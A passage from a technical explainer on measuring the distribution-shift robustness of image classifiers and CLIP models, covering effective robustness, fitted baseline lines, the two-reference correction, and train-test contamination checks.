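| satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| wildlife cameras | wildlife cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |

Even old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the training images most similar to it, fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it.

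Nobody has fully explained the regularity, but Miller and colleagues show how it can arise in a simple case. Suppose that there are two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and that images are points scattered around *y***μ** with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights **θ** then has accuracy Φ(**θ**·**μ** / σ‖**θ**‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift rescales **μ** by α and σ by γ, and pushes the class centres a distance β in a random direction **Δ**. Substituting these into the formula gives

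$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term gives a straight line with slope α/γ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the second term is close to zero for every classifier. But a model trained on extra data containing information about **Δ** could be well above the line. Real images are far more complicated than this, but the argument fits the fact that most models on these lines trained on only one dataset.

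### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the accuracy a model has on the shifted set beyond what the line predicts. With slope *w* and intercept *b*, and with expit as the inverse of the logit,

$$\text{predicted accuracy} = \text{expit}\big(w\cdot\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{expit}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

$$\text{effective robustness} = z - \text{predicted accuracy}.$$

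The values for models A and B come from an invented line with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.5. Model A's clean accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.35, which expit converts to a predicted accuracy of 41.4%. The model scored 60%, so its effective robustness is +18.6 points. Model B's clean accuracy of 63% has a logit of 0.53. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.97, or a predicted accuracy of 27.5%. It scored 50%, so its effective robustness is +22.5 points.

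The models in the next table show what is wrong with the simpler measures. They all lie exactly on this line, so none has any effective robustness.

| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 7.6 | 24% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 31.8 | 36% |
| 76% | 41.4% | 34.6 | 54% |
| 90% | 66.8% | 23.2 | 74% |
| 95% | 80.9% | 14.1 | 85% |

The weakest model has the smallest drop in accuracy, so it looks the most robust by that measure, while models in the middle look fragile. The share of clean accuracy that a model retains rises steadily with clean accuracy. Under either measure, part of a new model's apparent gain in robustness may therefore be what any model with the same clean accuracy would achieve.

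The choice of measure may not matter much when the differences are large. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports both the share of accuracy retained and effective robustness for a range of encoders, averaged over five shift benchmarks. On both measures, CLIP models without further training ranked first, followed by CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and then classifiers trained only on ImageNet, which typically lost more than half of their accuracy.

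Each shifted test set needs its own fitted line, and high effective robustness on one set is weak evidence of high effective robustness on another. In Taori and colleagues' study, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 across the non-standard models.

### Fitting the line

To fit the line, an evaluator takes a set of baseline models that trained on the same data and scores each on both test sets, using the same classes for both. With *u* for a model's clean logit, *v* for its shifted logit and bars for averages, ordinary least squares gives

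$$w = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}, \qquad b = \bar v - w\,\bar u.$$

A line can be drawn through any two models, so checking whether a line is a good description requires many models, and they should cover a wide range of accuracies. Suppose that all the baseline models score between 70% and 80% on clean photographs. In that range, lines with slopes of 1.0 and 1.3 that cross at 75% differ by at most about two points, so a little scatter could make it impossible to tell which is right. But for a new model with 90% clean accuracy, one line predicts 66.8% and the other 73.6%, so its effective robustness would differ by nearly seven points depending on which line was used.

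*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gets the necessary range by training extra models on random fractions of the training set. Taori and colleagues refitted their line on 1,000 random resamples of the baseline models, which gives a margin of error for the line. An evaluator should publish that margin and the list of baseline models, because the line may cause more error than the limited number of test images.

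### What a negative value means

A negative effective robustness means the model does worse on the shifted set than baseline models with the same clean accuracy. Nearly every model loses accuracy under the shift, including those with positive effective robustness, so the sign doesn't show whether accuracy fell. If model A had scored 38% on the shifted set, its effective robustness would be −3.4.

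Small negative values are often noise. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 on ImageNetV2, whose 10,000 photographs give a margin of error of nearly a point. The result does show that training on 300 times as much data produced no measurable robustness.

Least squares also guarantees that some baseline models get negative values, because the line runs through the middle of them. Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models averaged +3.9 and the CIFAR-10 models −1.7. The CIFAR-10 average is negative partly because the ImageNet models raised the line. When models have trained on different data, it is fairer to predict their accuracy using a clean test set for each data source.

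### Choosing a model and explaining one

Someone choosing a model should look at accuracy on images like the ones it will have to classify. Model A is the better choice for any mixture of the two kinds of image in the example, whatever its effective robustness. If a proportion *q* of the images will be of the shifted kind, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,x + q\,z.$$

Giving CLIP a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels raised its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on photographs and lowered it by 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. On a mix of the two, the change improves overall accuracy unless more than about 77% of the images are sketches.

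Explaining why a model does well on sketches requires effective robustness, because it excludes the performance expected from the model's general accuracy. A rough estimate can use a line with a slope of 1 through ResNet-101's scores on photographs and sketches. By this estimate, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches falls from 35 points to 19 when the classifier is added. One baseline model is far too few for reliable figures, but the decrease is clear.

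A model can also have high effective robustness but be too inaccurate to be useful. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with a robustness technique minus that of the same model without it. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 but an average relative robustness of −8.5. The training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that they did worse than ordinary models on both clean and shifted images.

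Among models without extra training data, the most accurate on ImageNet-R scored 57.8% and had an effective robustness of 7.5. Another adversarially trained model had the highest effective robustness in the group, at 22.7. Readers can calculate whichever measure they need if papers publish both the clean and shifted accuracies.

### Where the line fails

The line bends on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Standard models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines, and Shi and colleagues excluded the dataset.

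Some corruptions also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an *R*² of only 0.44. The *R*² rose to 0.93 with noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together, as they do in real pictures. Every ImageNet-C corruption gave a closer linear fit than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, for reasons that remain unclear.

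The most serious failure they found was in Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue samples and the shifted set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. A line fitted to these accuracies would be useless, and so would any effective robustness calculated from it.

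Clean and shifted accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 networks for one to ten passes through the data. In almost every network, longer training slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They found similar reversals in four of five other datasets. The cause is probably a shortcut that indicates one class in the training images and another in the shifted ones, so relying on it raises clean accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy.

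Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all the networks on one plot. Researchers who keep only the models with the best clean accuracy will also miss any model that is more robust but has lower clean accuracy.

Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images where the region was a misleading clue to the label. Clean and shifted accuracy rose together when the labels were correct, but when many labels were corrupted and training continued until the models had memorised every label, models with higher clean accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Stopping training earlier restored a positive but weaker relation. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data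 reduced shifted accuracy. Web captions are noisy too, but these experiments used conventional classifiers, so they don't establish that contrastive encoders behave the same way.

A line that fits a whole test set well can also hide a part of it where the trend reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches a shifted test set for groups of related images where the trend doesn't hold, and reports such groups in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team trained thousands of models and set aside images that were simply hard to classify. Because the method looks for exceptions, its results don't estimate how common they are in practice. But they are a good reason to calculate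 accuracy separately for recognisable groups, such as the individual styles in ImageNet-R.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that a benchmark with a clean line may leave out the shifts under which shortcuts cause errors. If so, the line partly reflects which test sets researchers have built, and a model on it could still depend heavily on shortcuts.

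### Reliance on a misleading cue

For generative models, clean results can fail to predict robustness. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked 18 of them whether particular objects were in a picture. They ranked the models once on questions about random objects and once on questions about absent objects that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room. The rank correlation was −0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. These models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the result doesn't contradict the line, which describes models with the same training data.

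Instead of fitting a line, Mohammad and Younis measure how much a model relies on each cue:

$$\text{reliance} = \text{error when the cue misleads} - \text{error with a matched control}.$$

To test reliance on writing, the researchers paste the name of an absent object onto the picture, and as a control they paste the name of the object shown. To test reliance on scene context, they digitally erase an object and ask whether it is there, and as a control they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's predicted error in a new setting is its error on the original questions plus, for each cue, its reliance on that cue multiplied by the proportion of questions on which the cue misleads. For example, a model with an original error of 10% and a reliance of 40 percentage points on one cue would have a predicted error of 30% if that cue misled on half the questions.

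Reliance on pasted words predicted which models SCAM's real sticky notes would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the measure. Mohammad and Younis also used the predicted errors to choose models for new images on which most questions were misleading. On two image collections, the chosen models had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by their original error alone. On a third collection, COCO, the method brought no such improvement, although they had predicted one.

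## Comparing models trained on different data

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy expected of baseline models with the same ImageNet accuracy. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy measures performance on the kind of image it was trained on. For a contrastive encoder trained on captioned web images, ImageNet's photographs are already a mild shift, so its ImageNet accuracy may understate its general ability. If so, the expected accuracy on the shifted set is too low, and the encoder's effective robustness comes out too high.

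In this invented example, model C was trained on ImageNet and model D on web photographs. Each does better on test images from its own source, and both score the same on the shifted set. The line has the same slope (1) and intercept (−0.842) whichever clean test set is the reference.

| | Model C (ImageNet) | Model D (web) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | 76% | 63% |
| Accuracy on web photographs | 63% | 76% |
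| Accuracy on the shifted set | 50% | 50% |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | −7.7 points | +7.7 points |
| Effective robustness, web photographs as reference | +7.7 points | −7.7 points |

The two models handle the shift equally well, but each looks robust when the reference photographs come from the other model's training source.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

Researchers were using ImageNet as the reference to find out why CLIP was so robust before anyone had pointed out this problem. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from language, the sentences that describe the classes at test time, and the contrastive training objective. They could rule out the first because, in earlier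 work, training on a random part of a dataset had moved models along the line but not off it.

Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions to test the effect of language. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an early release listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to build ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images with their original titles, descriptions and tags. The text includes the class name for about 94% of these images.

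They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same images and their labels. The classifiers learned much faster, so the fairest comparison is with classifiers that were trained on only part of the data and reached clean accuracy similar to the CLIP model's.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
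|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all the images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

CLIP did slightly better than the comparable classifiers on ObjectNet and slightly worse on sketches. Learning from captions clearly didn't make it nearly as robust as OpenAI's model. Starting with OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

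Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training with almost no language on YFCC-15M, a web dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this dataset have positive effective robustness. The team started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

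In over a hundred trials that varied the templates and class names in the sentences used at test time, some choices raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Such gains are misleading because random guessing can produce them too. A model with 76% clean accuracy and 41.4% shifted accuracy lies exactly on the previous section's invented line. If it guesses on half the images, its accuracies fall to about 38% and 20.7%. The line predicts only 12.0% shifted accuracy for a model with 38% clean accuracy, so guessing has raised its effective robustness by 8.7 points.

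Contrastive training on ImageNet's images without captions also gave little or no effective robustness, which left the kind of training images as the main cause. There is strong evidence that effective robustness didn't require language or the contrastive objective, at least in models of this size, but weaker evidence about what makes one collection of images better than another, because the experiments compared only two.

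### Mixing six web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (captioned images from unspecified web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and Wikipedia. They trained CLIP models with the same image network on 5 to 15 million images from each source.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and illustrations, gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch. RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources fell on the same line.

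Training on a mixture of sources produced intermediate robustness and did not combine the sources' strengths. With 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION, the models' line fell between the lines for the two separate sources. Using all 30 million images gave much the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. When Nguyen and colleagues combined 2.7 million images from each of the six sources, models trained on the mixture were less robust on each test than models trained on the best single source for that test.

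Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one data source, gave accuracies on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of both sources. A developer can therefore estimate how adding a source would affect robustness without training a new model on the combined data.

Their mathematical explanation uses a two-class case like the one in the previous section. Training images are points scattered around *y***θ**, where *y* is 1 or −1. The clean test set is scattered around *y***θ**₁ and the shifted one around *y***θ**₂, with signal-to-noise ratios ρ₁ and ρ₂. With many dimensions and many images, a linear classifier's accuracy on test set *j* is approximately Φ(*k*ρ*ⱼ* cos(**θ***ⱼ*, **θ**)), where *k* depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training method. Dividing one transformed accuracy by the other removes *k*:

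$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}.$$

More data or a better training method moves a model along the line. Only a different kind of data, with a different direction **θ**, changes the slope. Mixing two datasets averages their directions, which gives a slope between those of the two datasets.

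According to the same formula, the slope gets steeper if the training data become more like the shifted images or less like ImageNet. When ImageNet is the only reference, a steep line for web-trained models could come from either change.

### Which images in the mixture help

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which styles appeared in the training data. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions plus different parts of DomainNet, keeping the training sets comparable in size, and tested all the models on sketches of the same classes.

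| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| photographs and every other DomainNet style, but no DomainNet sketches | 30.1 |
| the same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| the same, but with the added sketches from classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| every style, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles improved results on sketches that the model had never trained on. Adding sketches of some classes to the training data made results slightly worse when those classes were also among the possible answers. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes avoided this problem and improved results considerably.

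Training on a varied mixture of styles doesn't guarantee good results on all of them. Doodles from "Quick, Draw!" were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes got 50.7% of new doodles of those classes right, but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes, even though it had trained on those other classes in different styles.

Kempf and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on similar mixtures. More varied data helped the classifiers too, but CLIP did consistently better, perhaps because captions contain more information than labels. This result qualifies the conclusion that language supervision contributes almost nothing. The two studies used different data and test classes, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a large web dataset.

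The size of a training dataset still seems to affect robustness less than its source. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images follow the same trend.

### The reversal

Shi and colleagues showed that the problem with models C and D occurs in practice. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the reference, the line for the YFCC models was higher at all but the lowest accuracies, so they looked more robust. With the same models and ImageNetV2 scores, but a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher.

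Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean test sets, one for each training source. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on these sets and *z* is its accuracy on the shifted set, then

$$\text{predicted accuracy} = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big).$$

Effective robustness is still *z* minus the predicted accuracy, but the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. If both weights are 0.5 and *b* is −0.842, model C's logits of 1.153 and 0.532 give 0.5 × 1.153 + 0.5 × 0.532 − 0.842 ≈ 0, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 50%. The prediction for model D is the same, so neither model has any effective robustness.

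### Building the reference sets and fitting the plane

YFCC and LAION images come with captions but no class labels. To build labeled test sets, Shi and colleagues searched YFCC's tags and LAION's captions for ImageNet class names and kept an image only if exactly one class matched. For every class with at least 100 such images, they set aside 50 for testing and removed them from the training data. The resulting test sets contain 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. In each comparison, they scored models only on classes that appear in all the test sets used.

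Such labels are less reliable than human ones, since a caption can name something that isn't in the picture. The errors probably make the plane less accurate, but Shi and colleagues found that the sets still worked reasonably well.

Filling the plane requires models with many different combinations of the two clean accuracies. The team trained ResNet classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC and on 15 million LAION images, including versions that used 5% to 50% of the data. They also trained more than 50 models on mixtures of ImageNet and each web source. Adding some ready-made vision transformers brought the totals to 103 models for the YFCC comparison and 107 for the LAION one. They left out models with less than 5% accuracy on ImageNet.

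The table shows the *R*² of the fit with ImageNet alone and with both references.

| Shifted set | YFCC comparison, one reference | YFCC comparison, two references | LAION comparison, one reference | LAION comparison, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
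| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

ImageNet accuracy alone was a very poor predictor of performance on the two rendition sets when models trained on ImageNet and LAION were grouped together. For ImageNet-R, predictions were off by an average of 9.2 points with ImageNet accuracy as the only reference and 1.3 points with two references.

### What happened to CLIP's advantage

The next table gives effective robustness for the 14 LAION models used to fit the plane and for OpenCLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded. The downloaded models, which were not used in the fit, have a ViT-B/32 network and were trained on the full LAION-400M dataset.

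| Shifted set | Fitted LAION models, one reference | Fitted LAION models, two references | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.59 | 1.30 |

For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The ImageNet models in the LAION comparison rose from −5.05 to −0.02, so their apparent weakness disappeared. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers when the evaluation accounts for both training sources.

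The near-zero averages for the fitted models are limited evidence for the second predictor, because adding a predictor can't make a least-squares fit worse, and one that separates two groups of models can absorb the difference between them, whatever caused it. Predictions for models outside the fit are a better test. When the team left the ImageNet–LAION mixtures out of the fit, the average error in predicting them rose only from 1.2 to 1.6 points on ImageNet-R, but nearly doubled on ObjectNet, from 1.5 to 2.9.

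The OpenCLIP results are the strongest support for the plane, because those models had trained on far more images than any of the fitted CLIP models. The plane accounted for all of their 39-point advantage on sketches, where they scored 1.3 points below its prediction. But on ImageNet-R they scored 7.5 points above the prediction, several times the usual error for fitted models. Some of this gap could come from extending the plane beyond the models used to fit it, or OpenCLIP may be somewhat more robust to those renditions.

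### Whether the second reference removes too much

This method may also hide real robustness. LAION contains renditions as well as photographs, so a test set drawn from it presumably does too. A model that is good at renditions will score higher on that test set, which raises its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R. The method would then subtract part of the ability that ImageNet-R is supposed to measure.

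Suppose that a fifth of a reference set is renditions. Two models both get 70% of its photographs right, but one gets 60% of its renditions right and the other 20%. Their scores on the whole set are 68% and 60%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from renditions, and from it the plane can predict which model will do better on ImageNet-R. A model with an effective robustness of zero would then only be as good at ImageNet-R's renditions as its results on LAION's renditions suggested.

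This is an argument, not an experimental finding. It can't explain all the results, because the LAION models' advantage also disappeared on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs. It is most relevant to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the corrections were largest. An evaluator could test it by removing the renditions from the LAION reference set and refitting the plane. If CLIP's advantage on renditions came back, the original reference set had been hiding it. Shi and colleagues didn't run this test.

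Even if the advantage did come back, it wouldn't show that CLIP can handle unfamiliar styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on renditions largely because its training data include them. Using photographs alone as the reference would show how useful that training was, while using the full LAION set comes closer to testing whether the model does better than its training data would suggest.

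Shi and colleagues recognise part of the problem. Their method assumes that the two reference sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted set, and they note that ImageNet-R and similar sets may no longer be out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

### Limits of the two-reference method

To use this method, an evaluator must know what data each model was trained on and have a test set from each source. The method could in principle handle three or more sources, but it would need many more models to fit the baseline. It also works only when accuracy on clean data predicts accuracy on shifted data, so it wouldn't help with the hospital data in Camelyon17.

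Some techniques make it unclear what the training distribution was. WiSE-FT, for example, averages the weights of a CLIP model with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Measured against two references, WiSE-FT models that started from LAION had an effective robustness of 4.7 points on average and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. This could be a real gain, but nobody has established which mixture of ImageNet and LAION images corresponds to the averaged weights. Shi and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT. They are equally cautious about SLIP, which adds training on altered copies of the images to the usual CLIP objective.

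The method isn't a replacement for a single reference when all the models were trained on the same data, and the two measures can then rank the models' robustness differently. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation between the measures (Kendall's τ) was −0.49, so they put about three quarters of the pairs of models in opposite orders.

### Where Fang and Shi agree

Both teams attribute CLIP's apparent advantage to its training data. The criticism of using a single reference doesn't undermine the ImageNet-Captions experiments, because their CLIP models and classifiers were trained on the same images, so any bias from using ImageNet as the reference affects both groups equally. The criticism still applies to the comparison between YFCC and ImageNet models, which were trained on different images.

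Researchers disagree on whether an advantage that comes from training data counts as robustness. Fang and colleagues think it does. They consider a model more robust if it loses less accuracy between ImageNet and sketches, and they see better data as one way to achieve this. Nguyen and colleagues defend this definition because nobody can say exactly what is in-distribution for a model trained on a large part of the web. They therefore measure robustness between two fixed test sets, whatever the model was trained on. Shi and colleagues instead test whether a model does better on the shifted set than its accuracy on both training sources would predict.

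Both measures are useful. Someone who needs an encoder for sketches can ignore Shi's correction, because a benefit from the training data is as useful to them as any other. But a claim that a new training method makes models more robust needs the correction, because the apparent gain may come from the training images. Crabbé and colleagues knew of Shi's result but kept ImageNet as their reference because they wanted to study models that clearly differed in how well they handled shifts from ImageNet.

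### When the training data are secret

Evaluators can't apply the two-reference method directly to ALIGN, BASIC, Flamingo or OpenAI's CLIP, because the training images for these early vision-language models are private. Evaluators could substitute LAION for the missing reference set, but the result would depend on how closely LAION resembled the private data.

An evaluator can still check whether a conclusion depends on the reference by calculating effective robustness separately with ImageNet, YFCC and LAION test sets, using baseline models trained on known data. If the model with undisclosed training data is ahead with one reference and behind with another, as in Shi's reversal, the results don't justify calling it more robust. If it is ahead with all of them, the claim is stronger, though an unknown source in its training data could still explain the lead.

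To compare training methods, researchers can avoid secret data by retraining both methods on the same public dataset. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, did this for CLIP and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve relating error to the amount of computation *C*:

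$$\text{error}(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha} + E.$$

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and *A*, *B* and α determine how quickly the error approaches *E*. CLIP was better with little computation, but MaMMUT overtook it somewhere between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, so a comparison at a single size could have favoured either model. The order was the same on three public datasets, so MaMMUT's advantage is unlikely to have come from one particular collection of images.

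The curves also give a limited comparison with private data, showing how useful it is for each task but not what it contains. OpenAI's released CLIP models, which were trained on a private dataset, did better on ImageNet than models trained on Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION, but worse at finding the right image for a caption. Models trained on DataComp matched OpenAI's on ImageNet. Public datasets usually consist of links, which can stop working. About 30% of the links in Re-LAION and in another of the three datasets were dead when Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded them, so two teams that use the same dataset may train on different images.

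Crabbé and colleagues suggest looking for signs of robustness inside the model. In many robust CLIP models, a few entries of the image vector are far larger than the rest. The team measured this with kurtosis, which for a vector with entries *hᵢ*, mean μ and standard deviation σ is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Kurtosis is about 3 for values drawn from a normal distribution, and it rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. For example, a vector of 512 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a kurtosis of 1, and changing one entry to 20 raises it to about 98. Measuring it in a model requires only the model and some ordinary photographs. Across 39 models, Crabbé and colleagues found values far above 3 only in robust ones. But some robust models lacked these large entries, including CLIP models that had kept part of their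 robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. So a high value is some evidence of robustness, but little can be concluded from a low one. Kurtosis also doesn't separate robustness from training data, because the team suspects that the large entries come from training on large and varied datasets.

Another option is to test every model on images unlike any it is likely to have trained on. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues argue that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions no longer meet this condition, because web datasets contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Their more unusual distortions are meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. This makes comparisons fairer when only the developer knows the training mixture, but it tests distortions rather than renditions, so a good score doesn't show whether a model could recognise a sketch without having trained on sketches.

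## Checking whether the test images are new to the model

A high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch could mean that a model recognises objects in styles it never trained on, or that its training set contained many similar images. To tell which, an evaluator has to examine the training images, retrain the model without some of them, or find test images that no training set is likely to contain.

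### The Instagram result

Hendrycks and colleagues met this problem in 2020, before CLIP existed, when they introduced ImageNet-R. They couldn't tell whether renditions were a distribution shift for a classifier pretrained on Instagram images, because Instagram contains a lot of artwork.

Their results on other test sets give some clues. All the models in this table use the same large ResNeXt-101 architecture, and lower figures are better.

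| Training | Photographs of 200 classes, error (%) | ImageNet-R, error (%) | ImageNet-C, mCE (%) | ImageNet-A, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 6.2 | 57.5 | 66.7 | 89.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 88.5 |
| with Instagram pretraining | 4.1 | 24.2 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Instagram pretraining helped far more than data augmentation on renditions, but less on corrupted photographs. This pattern would be expected if Instagram supplied the renditions that ImageNet lacks. But Instagram pretraining also cut the error by 35 points on ImageNet-A, which consists of ordinary photographs. Artwork doesn't explain that improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain on renditions came from artwork.

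### Copies and styles

Suppose a test set includes a pencil drawing of a lighthouse. If the training data contains the same drawing, or a slightly cropped copy, this is called sample contamination. The model may have trained on the drawing with a caption that names the object, so a correct answer could come from memorization.

If a test image is a pencil drawing of a lighthouse and the training data contain other pencil drawings, that is domain contamination, even if none of them shows a lighthouse. The model still has to recognise a new drawing, but in a familiar style. Deleting every copy of the test image from the training data removes sample contamination but barely reduces domain contamination.

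### Removing near copies

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They turned every image into a vector with a CLIP encoder and counted two images as near duplicates if their vectors were less than 0.05 apart.

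| Test set | Images | With a near duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (under 0.1%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

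ObjectNet probably has no duplicates because its makers commissioned new photographs instead of collecting them from the web. ImageNet's validation set has more duplicates in ImageNet's training set than in LAION, so duplication slightly favours conventional classifiers on clean photographs.

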